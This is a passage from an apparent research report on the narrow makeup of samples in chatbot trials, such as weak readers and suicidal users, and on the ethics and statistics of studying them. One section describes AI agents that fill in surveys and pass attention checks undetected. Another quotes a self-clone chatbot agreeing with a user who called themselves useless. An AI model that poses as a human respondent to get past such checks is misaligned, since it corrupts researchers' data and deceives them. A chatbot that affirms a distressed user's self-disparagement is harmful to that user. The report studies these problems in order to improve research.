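*The Relationship Between Smartphone-Recorded Environmental Audio and Symptomatology of Anxiety and Depression* (Di Matteo, Fotinos and colleagues, 2020) recruited Canadian Prolific members and used an app on their phones to record 15 seconds of sound every five minutes for two weeks. Speech-recognition software then checked each recording for voices. Among the 84 people with enough data, those with fewer voices around them tended to be more depressed, with a correlation of −0.37. So even this small panel sample included people with noticeably different amounts of company. The measure is crude, since a television could count as company, and the study didn't compare panel members with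 other Canadians.

Online panels may attract isolated people because members can work from home at any hour and rarely have to meet anyone. But parts of some studies, such as the Zoom calls in Guingrich and Graziano's trial, might deter someone who has avoided company for years.

Isolated old people are probably scarce in online panels. Only 14% of Walters and colleagues' workers were 50 or older, compared with 45% of the national sample. Even Peter and colleagues' age-matched sample included nobody over 79.

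To find out whether lonely people are over- or under-represented in online panels, researchers would need to give the same loneliness scale, in the same format and season, to panel members and a random sample of the population. They would also need to compare people of similar ages. Otherwise, a surplus of lonely 30-year-olds in the panel could offset a shortage of lonely 80-year-olds and make the two averages match.

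### People who left school early are nearly absent

Only 1.0% of the workers Walters and colleagues sampled had not finished high school, compared with 14.7% of US adults. The sample of 984 included ten such people, but a representative sample of that size would have had about 144. Half of the workers had a college degree, roughly twice the national share.

Education is only a rough guide to literacy, since some people who left school at 15 read a great deal and some graduates struggle in a second language. Age explains part of the gap, because the workers were about 20 years younger than the national sample and older generations had less schooling, but it is unlikely to account for a fourteenfold difference. The national survey collected this information by telephone, so people who couldn't read could take part, whereas online panels present nearly everything as text.

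Researchers also have a legitimate reason to exclude weak readers. Hays and colleagues cite a study by Chandler and colleagues in which Mechanical Turk members who did badly on a test of comprehension and ability to answer questions gave less reliable data. Excluding such people reduces noise in a study of average effects, but researchers studying whether people misunderstand chatbots most need participants who are prone to misunderstanding.

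### How a slow reader drops out

To earn money from online studies, the retired builder who reads slowly would first have to find a platform, open an account and prove who he is. Prolific advertises "ID-checked participants" to researchers on its website, according to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026). For each study, he would then have to read a description and agree to a consent form. A nurse could go through the form with him in a clinic, but at home he would have to manage alone unless a relative helped.

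If he gets this far, he will face eligibility rules that platforms apply automatically. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) recruited 158 people to test polite, blunt and hesitant ways for a chatbot to correct a user's plans. It required English fluency, an approval rate above 97% and more than 250 earlier submissions. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) set almost the same rules for 234 people who told a chatbot about personal problems, but required only 150 earlier submissions.

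The builder has spoken English all his life, so the fluency rule shouldn't exclude him. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), which compared a friendly chatbot with a direct one, admitted only neurotypical people whose first language was English. It excluded anyone who reported dyslexia, neurodiversity (conditions such as autism) or a vision impairment. If the builder reads slowly because he has dyslexia, he would be ineligible.

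Derner and colleagues excluded people with dyslexia to avoid confounds, meaning other differences between people that could obscure the effect of the chatbot's style. This made sense for their experiment, in which 312 people had up to eight minutes to find an embassy on a map with a chatbot's help. About 76% succeeded with the friendly chatbot, compared with 62% with the direct one. But the friendly chatbot also offered encouragement and occasional remarks about the surroundings, which gave people more to read. For someone with dyslexia and a time limit, the extra text might cancel out the benefit or even reverse it, and the exclusion left that possibility untested.

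The approval rate, the share of a participant's submissions that researchers accept, is a subtler obstacle. Someone with 251 submissions can have at most seven rejections and stay above 97%. If the builder misreads the instructions in one study out of 20, and researchers reject that work, his rate will settle at about 95%. Derner and colleagues set a lower minimum of 85%.

Slow readers also need more time to build up hundreds of submissions, and they earn less per hour because panels usually pay by the task. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox and colleagues paid £1.20 for a study that took about eight minutes, or £9 an hour. Someone who takes twice as long earns £4.50 an hour, and would need about 67 hours to complete 250 such studies instead of 33. Many people would stop long before then. Walters and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly a quarter of Mechanical Turk workers leave and are replaced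 every three months, so a rule that favours experience selects people who found the work worth continuing. Di Matteo and colleagues required only 20 earlier studies, but partly to make sure that participants were "generally technology literate".

Equipment requirements can also exclude people. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025), 162 people chatted in writing with a companion chatbot for ten minutes, and they had to use a desktop or laptop computer. If the builder has only a phone, he can't take part, although he may use that phone to ask a chatbot about his medication.

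People with low literacy who join a study can still be excluded from it. Derner and colleagues included two attention checks, and participants had to pass both. The example they gave told people to ignore all the instructions and select "Disagree", which tests reading as well as attention. *Polite But Boring?* excluded ten people for not following instructions or for giving poor written answers, such as pasting in the experiment's own questions. The rule is reasonable, but a slow reader's confused answer could look much like a careless one.

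Long trials require participants to log in and answer surveys for weeks, but few people left Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial once they had started chatting. Most of the selection probably happens earlier, when people don't join a panel or don't qualify for a study.

A series of modest obstacles can nearly eliminate a group. Take an invented population in which 15% of people have low literacy, and a study with seven filters. Suppose that each filter lets through 95% of strong readers but only 70% of weak ones. The share of strong readers who get through all seven is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. For weak readers it is 0.70⁷, or about 8%. Their share of the final sample is

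(0.15 × 0.08) ÷ (0.15 × 0.08 + 0.85 × 0.70) ≈ 2%

The actual loss of weak readers could be smaller, because those who pass one filter are probably more likely than other weak readers to pass the next. Still, a sample can end up with hardly any weak readers even if no researcher meant to exclude them.

### Why quotas and weights don't restore the missing people

Researchers often answer doubts about their samples by pointing to census quotas, as Kirk and colleagues could for age, gender and race. A quota reserves a certain number of places for, say, white men in their late sixties, but doesn't control which of them take part. A retired accountant who has completed 600 surveys could take a place instead of a builder of the same age and race, and the sample would still match the census on every trait in the quota.

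In Walters and colleagues' data, a large gap in depression also remained after adjusting for demographics. They concluded that weighting Mechanical Turk workers to be demographically representative would not make their health representative. A quota might introduce a new error. If older workers are less depressed than other people their age, recruiting more of them would correct the sample's age distribution but under-represent depressed older people.

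Weighting is a correction that researchers make afterwards. Each participant in a group gets the weight

group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

so that people from under-represented groups count for more. For Walters and colleagues' workers without a high-school diploma, the weight would be 14.7 ÷ 1.0, or about 14. Ten people would then carry 14.7% of the result.

This makes the sample look representative, but it makes the results less precise. Each of the ten now has 14 times the usual influence, so one odd answer can change the results a lot. By a standard approximation, an average from the 984 weighted participants would be only about as precise as one from 345 unweighted participants. In a two-arm trial, findings about people without a diploma would still come from about five people per arm.

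A more serious problem, which more data would not solve, is that weighting assumes that the people in a group who took part respond like those who did not. The ten early school leavers on the panel chose a pastime that consists of reading and typing, so they may read as well as the graduates. If so, counting each of them 14 times would still leave out early school leavers who read poorly, and researchers could conclude with unjustified confidence that an overconfident chatbot is safe for people with little education.

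If the sample contains nobody from a group, the weighting formula divides by zero. Researchers can merge the missing group with a similar one, for example by giving more weight to people who finished high school but went no further, so that they also represent people who didn't finish. This assumes that the two groups react to the chatbot in the same way, which the trial needed to test.

Weighting works much better for distress. If a sample has too many people with moderate depression, researchers who have measured depression and know the national rate can count those people for less and still have plenty of real participants to work with. Weighting cannot supply the reactions of people in acute psychosis if none of them took part.

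### Answers from machines

All these figures assume that a person answered the questions. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, describes an AI agent he built to take surveys on its own. It passed attention checks, logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths" (questions that a machine can answer easily but most people can't) 99.8% of the time. According to *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026), this is probably because researchers designed the usual checks to catch inattentive people, and language models are good at following instructions.

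Westwood's experiment shows that AI agents *can* fill in surveys undetected, but it didn't measure how many do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he overstates the danger and conflates separate risks, though they agree that some contamination is substantial. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise the company, and the journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study whose answer was "not yet". Two of the study's authors work for Prolific. Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher, called the analysis rigorous but warned that organised human fraud is a wider problem.

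There is better evidence that people use AI for parts of a study. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. This doesn't prove that they used a chatbot, since some may have pasted their own notes or copied the question for another reason. But the figure is high enough to cast doubt on written answers as a record of what people think.

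This contamination is a particular problem for chatbot trials. If a participant has a language model write their side of the conversation, the trial records one chatbot talking to another. An AI agent can also answer a depression questionnaire and produce a plausible score for a person who doesn't exist, so the apparent number of distressed panel members may be too high or too low. The surveys by Walters, Kjell and Hays predate ChatGPT, so their figures don't have this problem.

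Efforts to stop fraud may also make it harder for weak readers to take part. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman, who studies online panels, explains that many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad with little English who wanted the money. Screening for poor English will exclude some of them, along with some native speakers who read and write badly. Weak readers can now ask a chatbot to explain the questions and tidy up their answers. That might get them past the filters for the first time, but their polished replies would make them look like strong readers. If researchers block pasting to keep out machine-written answers, weak readers lose that help and may disappear from the sample again.

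## What do ethics rules require when participants may be vulnerable?

People who read poorly mostly drop out of panel studies without anyone planning it, but researchers often exclude severely distressed people deliberately, to protect them. The main ethics codes don't require this. They allow research on vulnerable people if the risks are reasonable and the safeguards adequate, and the newer codes warn against leaving such people out. But a researcher who wants to include suicidal people in a trial of a flattering chatbot faces a series of legal and practical problems, and excluding these people with a screening question avoids most of those problems.

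### What the Common Rule asks of a study

In the United States, the main text is the Common Rule, a policy on human research shared by federal departments. As of June 2026, the government's online copy, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, lists "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" among the things the policy covers. This would include giving one participant a warm chatbot and another a cold one.

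A study poses minimal risk if its potential harms are no more likely or severe than those of daily life or routine examinations. Because severity counts as well as likelihood, even a small chance of grave harm can exceed this threshold. If a minimal-risk study is of a type on an official list, the board's chair or an experienced reviewer can approve it without a meeting. If the risk is more than minimal, the board has to meet and vote, and it usually reviews the study again at least once a year. The consent form for such a study must also explain whether compensation or treatment is available for injuries.

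The definition leaves open whose daily life counts. If it is the participant's own, ten minutes a day with a warm chatbot would add almost no risk for a man who already talks to a companion app for four hours every night. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) rejects this reasoning in its *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans*. It says boards should compare research risks with those an average healthy person faces. Otherwise, researchers could expose poor or sick people to more danger just because their lives are already dangerous.

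The CIOMS guidelines also rule out comparisons with activities that are unacceptably risky. Nobody knows whether everyday use of a flattering chatbot is unacceptably risky for a person with psychosis. A board therefore has to guess how dangerous the chatbot is before approving a study to measure that danger.

The Common Rule also requires that risks be reasonable in relation to the benefits to participants, "if any", and to the importance of the knowledge the research may produce. A chatbot built to flatter people has no therapeutic purpose, but a board can still approve a trial of it if the knowledge is important enough. Boards should count only the risks that come from the research, not those of therapies that participants would receive anyway. By similar reasoning, if a woman already spends her evenings with a flattering chatbot, a board might count only the risks that the trial adds.

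Under the policy, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, as research risks. They are not told to count what happens to users if nobody does the study, although a researcher could raise that when explaining why the knowledge is important.

### Lonely adults are not on the list

The Common Rule requires fair selection of participants. Review boards should take particular care over people "vulnerable to coercion or undue influence", and a study that is likely to include them needs additional safeguards. Its examples of such people are children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and people who are economically or educationally disadvantaged. The examples do not include adults who are lonely, depressed, bereaved or suicidal.

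A board may add to the list, which only gives examples. But the clause concerns people who might be unduly influenced to join a study against their own interests, while the worry about chatbots is that a vulnerable user might join freely, fully understanding the consent form, and be harmed by the chatbot afterwards. The safeguards would not obviously apply to the pharmacist whose marriage has just ended, because she can understand the form. They could apply to someone in acute psychosis whose illness impairs their ability to decide.

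The retired builder who reads slowly fits the Common Rule's list of vulnerable groups better, at least if he reads slowly because of poor schooling. Researchers must give him the information in language he can understand, and they may read the consent form aloud to him or present it orally in front of a witness. People with little schooling are nearly absent from online panels, even though the Common Rule names them and gives researchers ways to include them. Nobody is in the room to read to the builder in a panel study, but researchers could easily add a recording.

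Children have further protections in research that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or supports. Parents normally have to give permission, and the child has to assent, which means actively agreeing rather than just failing to object. What else a board needs depends on the risk. Take a trial that gives a 15-year-old girl a flattering chatbot:

- If the trial poses minimal risk, her assent and one parent's permission can be enough.
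- If it poses a minor increase over minimal risk and offers her no direct benefit, it must be likely to yield vitally important knowledge about a disorder or condition that she has. Both parents normally have to agree.
- If it meets neither standard, researchers need a decision from the head of HHS, who first consults experts and invites public comment.

A depressed girl could qualify under the second standard, but a healthy girl could not unless the board accepted that adolescence is itself a "condition". When the risk is slightly raised, researchers would therefore find it easier to test the chatbot on depressed teenagers than on healthy ones. This makes some sense, since depressed teenagers stand to gain more from the knowledge. But it makes it harder to study whether ordinary adolescence makes people susceptible, which concerned the National Academy of Medicine's panellist.

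### The exemption for harmless studies

Some studies don't need full review. The Common Rule exempts "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance to take part. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, physically non-invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect. The researcher must have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The rule's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles in a noisy room. The study must also meet one of three privacy conditions, one of which is recording answers so that nobody can readily identify the participants.

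The exemption allows deception only if participants agree to it after being told that they will be unaware of, or misled about, the nature or purposes of the study. For example, a researcher could give half the participants a flattering chatbot if they had all agreed beforehand that some details would stay hidden until the end.

In recommendations published by HHS (2017), a committee that advises the department explained how it would apply these conditions. It interpreted "brief" as a few minutes to a few hours within a single day. In one of its examples, a study plays music to nursing-home patients every night and measures their mood after two weeks. The committee considered the music benign but the intervention too long for the exemption. By that standard, a single chat about a quarrel might qualify, but a month of daily chats would not.

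In another example, students try out a simulated dating app and are rejected by a "date" played by a member of the research team. The students know in advance that the researchers are withholding something. The committee still refused the exemption, because many students would probably feel ashamed and humiliated. A study in which a chatbot tells a woman that her treatment of her sister was morally unacceptable might not qualify for the same reason. The committee only advises, so a university could decide differently.

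The exemption gives researchers a reason to exclude vulnerable people, since doing so may save them a good deal of paperwork. The committee recommended checking whether a study could offend or harm *any* prospective participant, given the characteristics of the population. The same ten-minute chat might therefore be exempt if every participant is in good mental health, but need a board's approval if some have suicidal thoughts.

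### Codes that count the harm of exclusion

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, used to focus mainly on keeping vulnerable people out of studies where possible. The association changed this in 2024. According to AMA's *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards*, the physician Jack Resneck wrote that participants in the consultations had consistently blamed exclusion by default for "enormous gaps in medical knowledge" about certain populations.

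The revised declaration recognises that vulnerability can be fixed or change with a person's circumstances, which fits bereaved or newly isolated users better than a list of vulnerable groups does. Researchers now have to weigh the harms of excluding people against the harms of including them. They should still study particularly vulnerable people only if a less vulnerable group won't do, or if leaving them out would perpetuate or worsen the disparities they face. For example, a trial on whether flattery strengthens delusions would be hard to run without patients with psychosis, but a trial on whether people enjoy flattery would have trouble justifying their inclusion.

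The CIOMS guidelines make a similar argument from history. Researchers once excluded children, pregnant women and other women of reproductive age because that was the easiest way to protect them. As a result, doctors knew too little about how to treat these groups, which the guidelines call a serious injustice. Researchers must now justify excluding groups that need special protection. The guidelines also moved away from labelling whole classes of people as vulnerable, a change associated with the *Revised CIOMS International Ethical Guidelines* (2016).

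The comparison with medicines is imperfect because pregnant women sometimes need drugs, whereas nobody needs a flattering chatbot. Excluding pregnant women from drug trials left their doctors guessing about treatments the women could not avoid. The case for including vulnerable people in chatbot trials is that many of them already use such products, and that companies or regulators could act on the results.

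The CIOMS guidelines can be used to argue for or against including people at risk, such as those who are suicidal, in a particular trial. Under the guidelines, boards should consider the harm that could come from not doing the research, which the Common Rule doesn't tell them to do. But the guidelines also list excluding people at significantly increased risk as an ordinary way to make a study safer, along with monitoring and clear criteria for stopping. Researchers have to balance these measures against scientific value and fair selection.

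The British Psychological Society's *Code of Human Research Ethics* covers psychologists in Britain, where Kirk and colleagues recruited. It normally classes research with vulnerable groups as more than minimal risk, and lists as examples children, people who lack capacity, and people in dependent or unequal relationships. It doesn't list lonely adults either. But significant deception, or a procedure that could cause psychological stress, also normally makes a study more than minimal risk, so a trial that concealed from distressed people that a chatbot was flattering them would probably qualify anyway.

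### How rules that permit inclusion lead to exclusion

Suppose a US team wants to know whether a flattering chatbot makes suicidal thoughts worse. It plans to recruit 200 depressed adults from an online panel and give half of them the flattering version for two weeks. The Common Rule does not forbid this study, but the team would run into problems almost immediately.

The chatbot may do harm and is not meant to treat anyone, so the value of what the trial teaches has to justify the whole risk. Healthy participants would probably suffer nothing worse than a bad decision or an unpleasant evening, but a suicidal participant could die. Even if a death is very unlikely, the ethics board will probably judge that the trial exceeds minimal risk.

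That judgement creates a problem with consent. The team would prefer not to tell participants that the chatbot has been instructed to agree with them, since they might then discount its praise. But the Common Rule requires researchers to explain a study's purposes and foreseeable risks. A board can let them omit part of this only if the study involves no more than minimal risk and meets other conditions, such as that it couldn't practicably be done otherwise. So the team can't keep the instruction secret if it includes suicidal participants.

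The chatbot team could partly solve this problem by telling everyone that there are several versions and that some agree too readily, without saying who will get which. Researchers in drug trials do the same when they tell patients that they may get a placebo (a dummy treatment) but not who will get it. This would be honest, but the warning might make participants more sceptical than ordinary users, so the trial could underestimate the effect of flattery.

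The team also has to ask about suicide, to find the people it wants to study and to notice if they get worse. The Common Rule doesn't mention suicide, but it does require researchers to monitor the data for participants' safety where appropriate. An ethics board is likely to ask what will happen if a participant reports a suicide plan in the middle of the night. Once the team asks about suicide, it should read the answers while the trial is running.

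Researchers usually know the members of an online panel only by a code and reach them through the platform's messages. This anonymity protects people who disclose embarrassing things, and it makes one of the exemption's privacy conditions easy to meet. But without a name and address, the team can't send help to a participant, whereas a nurse in a clinic could phone a patient or contact their doctor.

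The team could solve these problems by collecting contact details, paying a clinician to be on call, or recruiting through a hospital instead, but these measures take money and time. A screening question that removes suicidal people costs almost nothing, and it may also bring the trial back within minimal risk, which would again allow secrecy and a quicker review.

The screening question does less to help the people it excludes. Because the question is about suicide, anyone who answers yes still needs a response, such as a crisis line number. People the researchers turn away can also open a commercial chatbot a minute later.

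If a participant dies, people will ask why the board approved the trial. But if the board rejects it and users are later harmed in a way the trial would have revealed, nobody is likely to trace the harm to that decision. I would expect this to make boards and researchers cautious, even if none of them were careless or cowardly and every rule encouraged inclusion.

Researchers sometimes exclude people for reasons other than ethics, as Derner and colleagues did when they left out people with dyslexia to get a cleaner comparison. Researchers can also make a study safer through its content. Cheng and colleagues did this by choosing low-stakes quarrels.

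### The self-clone study

A study of chatbots that imitate their users shows how much cautious screening can exclude. In *Talking to an AI Mirror*, Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited Prolific members to test a "self-clone", a chatbot that plays the user's future self, who has overcome a current problem. To teach the chatbot their style, participants first spent eight minutes comforting a simulated, self-doubting friend. They then spent ten minutes discussing a problem of their own with one of two types of self-clone or with a chatbot that played a counsellor named Sam. Participants found the self-clones more emotionally and intellectually engaging than the counsellor.

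The researchers screened 1,300 people and found 271 eligible, of whom 180 took part. They excluded people with suicidal or homicidal thoughts, people with severe mental health problems who had great difficulty coping, and people who had recently changed their medication or treatment. They also excluded people who had no current mental health concerns, who strongly opposed the use of AI for mental health, or whose primary language was not English.

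The four in five people who failed the screen, 1,029 in all, did so for different reasons. Some were too ill, some were too well, and others had the wrong language or attitude. The people who took part weren't all healthy, since some were managing depression, anxiety disorders, autism or substance use. But the screen selected people with mild troubles, and their average score on a standard questionnaire indicated low to mild distress.

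A university ethics board approved the study, but Shirvani and colleagues describe the screening as their own "preventive safeguard", not as a board requirement. The lead researchers work in Canada, so the case is not a direct application of the Common Rule. It does show researchers choosing to exclude people on their own initiative, as one would expect if they anticipate a board's likely concerns.

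The researchers had good reasons for this. Nobody had tested this kind of chatbot before, and they warn that a copy of oneself could be uncanny or could disturb a person's sense of identity. Participants were also alone at home. In one conversation, a participant wrote that they sometimes felt like "the most useless person in the world", then laughed it off. The self-clone replied "Ha, exactly!" and called it a shared struggle. The participant seemed to enjoy this and thanked the chatbot at the end. Someone with severe depression might have read the same reply as their own future self agreeing that they were useless.

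That example supports the decision to screen, but it also shows what the study couldn't find out. The study found that self-clones hold the attention of mildly troubled people. The researchers note that more engagement does not guarantee better mental health. For a severely depressed person, a more engaging chatbot with a poorly judged sense of humour could be worse than a dull one. The researchers also used screening to set aside safety considerations for special cases and design questions about age, culture and digital literacy. This is acceptable for a first test lasting half an hour, but it would be much harder to justify if a company used the result to offer self-clones to everyone.

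### Company tests outside the rules

The Common Rule usually doesn't apply when a company compares two versions of its chatbot on its own customers. According to the eCFR, the policy covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. If a company pays for its own test and no participating department regulates the product in this way, the policy doesn't cover the test, however risky it is.

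Company tests can also fall outside the definition of research, which covers systematic investigations designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company that tests a warmer chatbot on 1% of its customers, only to decide whether to release it, can say that it wants to learn about its product and not about people in general. This distinction is weak, because the same test could produce both kinds of knowledge. But companies rarely need to rely on it for privately funded tests, because the lack of a federal connection already puts those tests outside the rules. Other laws may still apply, and a chatbot sold as a medical treatment could come under separate rules.

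University researchers face review more often, because many universities and journals expect it even for research without federal funding. When a company works with them, its product can go through review too. For instance, Fang and colleagues report that an ethics board approved the OpenAI and MIT trial. OpenAI did not need such approval to change GPT-4o's personality for ordinary users in 2025.

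The best-known dispute over this gap began in 2014, when Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published an experiment on "emotional contagion", the spread of moods from one person to another. For a week in 2012, Facebook had hidden some of the positive or negative posts from the news feeds of about 689,000 users. People who saw fewer positive posts then used very slightly fewer positive words and very slightly more negative ones.

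Facebook had not asked these users whether they wanted to take part, and the researchers relied on the users' acceptance of the site's general data policy. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After a public outcry, the journal published a note of concern about the lack of consent, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule.

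The Facebook experiment didn't screen out vulnerable people. If one user in a hundred was severely depressed, it included nearly 7,000 severely depressed people, far more than any panel study of chatbots. But Facebook gave them no chance to refuse, and because it didn't identify or monitor them, including them produced none of the knowledge that could have justified the risk.

Some people find it perverse that a company can give a flattering chatbot to millions of users, including suicidal ones, without asking an ethics board, while a researcher may never get permission to give the same chatbot to 100 depressed volunteers who consent and have a clinician on call. The trial exposes far fewer people and takes much better care of them. Unlike the company's release, it is also designed to detect and report any harm publicly. If the rules stop the trial, vulnerable people still get the chatbot,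 and its effects on them remain unknown.

One reply is that lax company practice doesn't justify lax research. Researchers are responsible for what they assign to people, and some participants would not have used a flattering chatbot outside the study. If current products are too dangerous for vulnerable users, the better remedy may be stricter rules for companies. The CIOMS ban on comparing a study's risks with those of unacceptably risky activities supports this reply, because without the ban, a reckless industry would lower the ethical standard for research on it.

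I think the reply answers the general complaint but not a narrower version of it. A product being on sale doesn't make it safe to assign to a suicidal person who has never used it. But if someone already talks to that product for hours every day, ten more minutes under supervision adds little risk, and assigning them a less flattering version might even reduce it. A board that considers the trial equally dangerous for both people overestimates the risk to the second, and excluding that person would also lose some of the most relevant evidence.

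## What can a general sample say about a small at-risk group?

A trial on the general public can correctly find that a chatbot has no effect on the average person's mental health and still miss severe harm to one user in 50. Recruiting more people helps only if some of them are at risk. Except where the text names a source, the calculations below are this report's own and apply standard formulas to published figures.

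### How an average hides harm

Suppose a chatbot harms a share p of its users by an amount d and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is then p × d. In Kirk and colleagues' comparison of friendly and cold chatbots, the interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. If the friendly versions had made 5% of people worse by a full standard deviation, the average effect would be

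0.05 × (−1) = −0.05

which is at the very edge of the interval. A fall of one standard deviation would take someone from the middle of the population to roughly the worst-off sixth. About 800 participants had a friendly version, so around 40 people could have got that much worse without the average ruling it out.

| Share of users harmed | Largest harm compatible with the interval |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 standard deviations |
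| 5% | 1 |
| 2% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 5 |

A fall of 2.5 standard deviations would take an average person into the worst-off 1%, and a fall of five is hardly possible on an ordinary questionnaire. The sample's average therefore puts almost no limit on how badly a group making up 2% of users or less could be harmed.

None of this is evidence that the harm happened. The best estimate was zero, and harm to nobody fits the data better than harm to 40 people. The result also counts against some more widespread harms. If the friendly versions had made a fifth of users worse by half a standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average would have been −0.10, well outside the interval. But if they had improved the emotional health of 95% of people by 0.05 standard deviations, the other 5% could have got worse by almost two standard deviations without contradicting the result.

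Researchers can learn a little more by comparing the spread of scores between groups. If a friendly chatbot badly harmed a few people and did not affect the rest, final scores would vary more in the group that used it. The width of the interval suggests that adjusting for starting scores removed about three quarters of the variance in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Harm of one standard deviation to 5% of people would raise the remaining variance by nearly a fifth, which researchers might be able to detect. Harm of the same size to 1% of people would raise it by about 4%, too little to distinguish from chance.

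### Testing the group directly

The alternative is to estimate the effect in the at-risk group and compare it with the effect in everyone else. The *standard error* of an estimate is roughly how far chance typically moves it from the truth. In a trial that splits N people equally between two chatbots, the standard error of the average effect is 2/√N, with outcomes in standard deviations. The same formula gives 2/√(Np) for the at-risk group and 2/√(N(1 − p)) for the rest. Squaring these, adding them and taking the square root gives the standard error of the difference between the two effects:

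2 / √(N p (1 − p))

A trial has 80% *power* if it would detect a real effect four times out of five. To reach that power, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. With 2,000 participants, the smallest detectable effects are as follows.

| What the trial is looking for | People in the at-risk group | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | any number | 0.13 |
| Subgroup difference, p = 50% | 1,000 | 0.25 |
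| Subgroup difference, p = 10% | 200 | 0.42 |
| Subgroup difference, p = 1% | 20 | 1.26 |

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that, even when two groups are the same size, the standard error of the difference in effect between them is twice that of the average effect. If that difference is also half as big as the average effect, detecting it as reliably takes 16 times as many people. *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* gives a less extreme example, in which a cancer trial that needs 240 patients to detect a treatment's overall effect would need 898 to detect that it works only on high-grade tumours, and more if one type of tumour were rarer.

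Finding no difference between subgroups is weak evidence that none exists. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* says that researchers rarely make trials large enough to test for such differences, so the results can give "a false sense of consistency". In Walters and colleagues' sample, 1% of people left school early. At that rate, a panel of 2,000 would include about 20 early school leavers. An overconfident chatbot could harm them much more than it harms graduates, and the test would probably miss the difference.

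Testing the group directly is still much better than relying on the average when the harm is concentrated in that group. If a chatbot harms only the loneliest 10% of users, a 2,000-person trial can detect the average effect only if those users get worse by about 1.25 standard deviations. The subgroup test can detect a decline of 0.42. Kirk and colleagues already have the loneliness scores for such a test, and their adjustment for starting scores makes estimates about twice as precise as the plain formula implies. With about 1,600 people on friendly or cold versions, they could probably detect an extra harm of about 0.23 standard deviations to the loneliest tenth without recruiting new participants.

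Statistically significant results in very small groups also usually exaggerate the true effect. Suppose the true extra harm to a 1% group is 0.3 standard deviations. In a trial of 2,000, an estimate has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so any significant harm the researchers found would be at least about 2.9 times the true size. They could even find a significant benefit by chance.

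### A harm button that nobody needed

A trial may record no instances of a harm such as a suicide attempt. If each of n people has a chance p of the event, the probability that it happens to nobody is (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so when a trial records no events, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the risk. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and recommends it to practising surgeons.

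Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, which ended the session and alerted the researchers. The 1,996 people who had at least one conversation pressed it only for technical faults. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the share of people who would use the button to report real harm is 3/1,996, or about 0.15%. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, and Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) gives the same figure for ChatGPT. If the bound applied to those users, up to 1.8 million of them would report real harm, though the true number could be zero.

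The bound is weaker for the people of most interest. Only about 800 participants had a friendly chatbot, which raises the bound to 0.38%, or 4.5 million users. The loneliest tenth of those 800 participants would be about 80 people, with a bound of nearly 4%. Counting the trial's 37,000 or so conversations instead of its participants would make the bound misleadingly tight, because 20 conversations with one resilient person provide little evidence about anyone else.

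*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many people they studied and for how long. Relying on a button is not thorough, because participants have to notice the harm, blame the chatbot and decide to press the button before the conversation ends. A man whose chatbot agrees that his colleagues are plotting against him may feel that someone finally understands him. A woman who gradually stops phoning her friends has no particular moment to report. Some people may also be too embarrassed to press the button, or worry about losing their bonus for completing the week. The button also missed the small difference in emotional health between people assigned emotional and political topics.

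If people reported only one harm in ten, the upper bound would be ten times higher, at 1.5%, or 18 million weekly users. Nobody knows the true reporting rate, so this figure only illustrates how much the upper bound depends on it. Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects that patients and doctors report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to determine how common a side effect is.

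Even if the button worked perfectly, that would not justify applying the bound to all ChatGPT users. The trial covered a month of short chats with British adults, while ChatGPT's users include teenagers and people who talk to it for hours. A harm that takes six months to develop would not show up in the trial, however many people took part.

### Too few people, or none

A trial with 20 at-risk people gives an imprecise answer about them. In a trial of 200,000 people that included 2,000 at-risk people, the smallest detectable subgroup difference would fall from 1.26 to about 0.13. Recruiting more people solves the problem, at least if the at-risk people who join are typical of the rest.

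If researchers screen out everyone with psychosis, p is zero, and a larger sample doesn't help. Any conclusion about people with psychosis would rest on an assumption that the trial couldn't test, and the small standard error from two million other participants might make that conclusion look much more reliable than it is.

Extrapolating to an excluded group is more reasonable when the groups studied show a trend. Suppose a flattering chatbot has no effect on people without depression, makes people with mild depression 0.1 standard deviations worse and makes people with moderate depression 0.2 worse. It would be reasonable to fear that people with severe depression, whom the trial excluded, would get worse by 0.3 or more. But the trend could also steepen sharply, or flatten because severely depressed people stop paying attention to the chatbot. For psychosis there may be no trend to extend,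 since a fixed delusion is more than a severe form of ordinary worry.

### Recruiting more at-risk people on purpose

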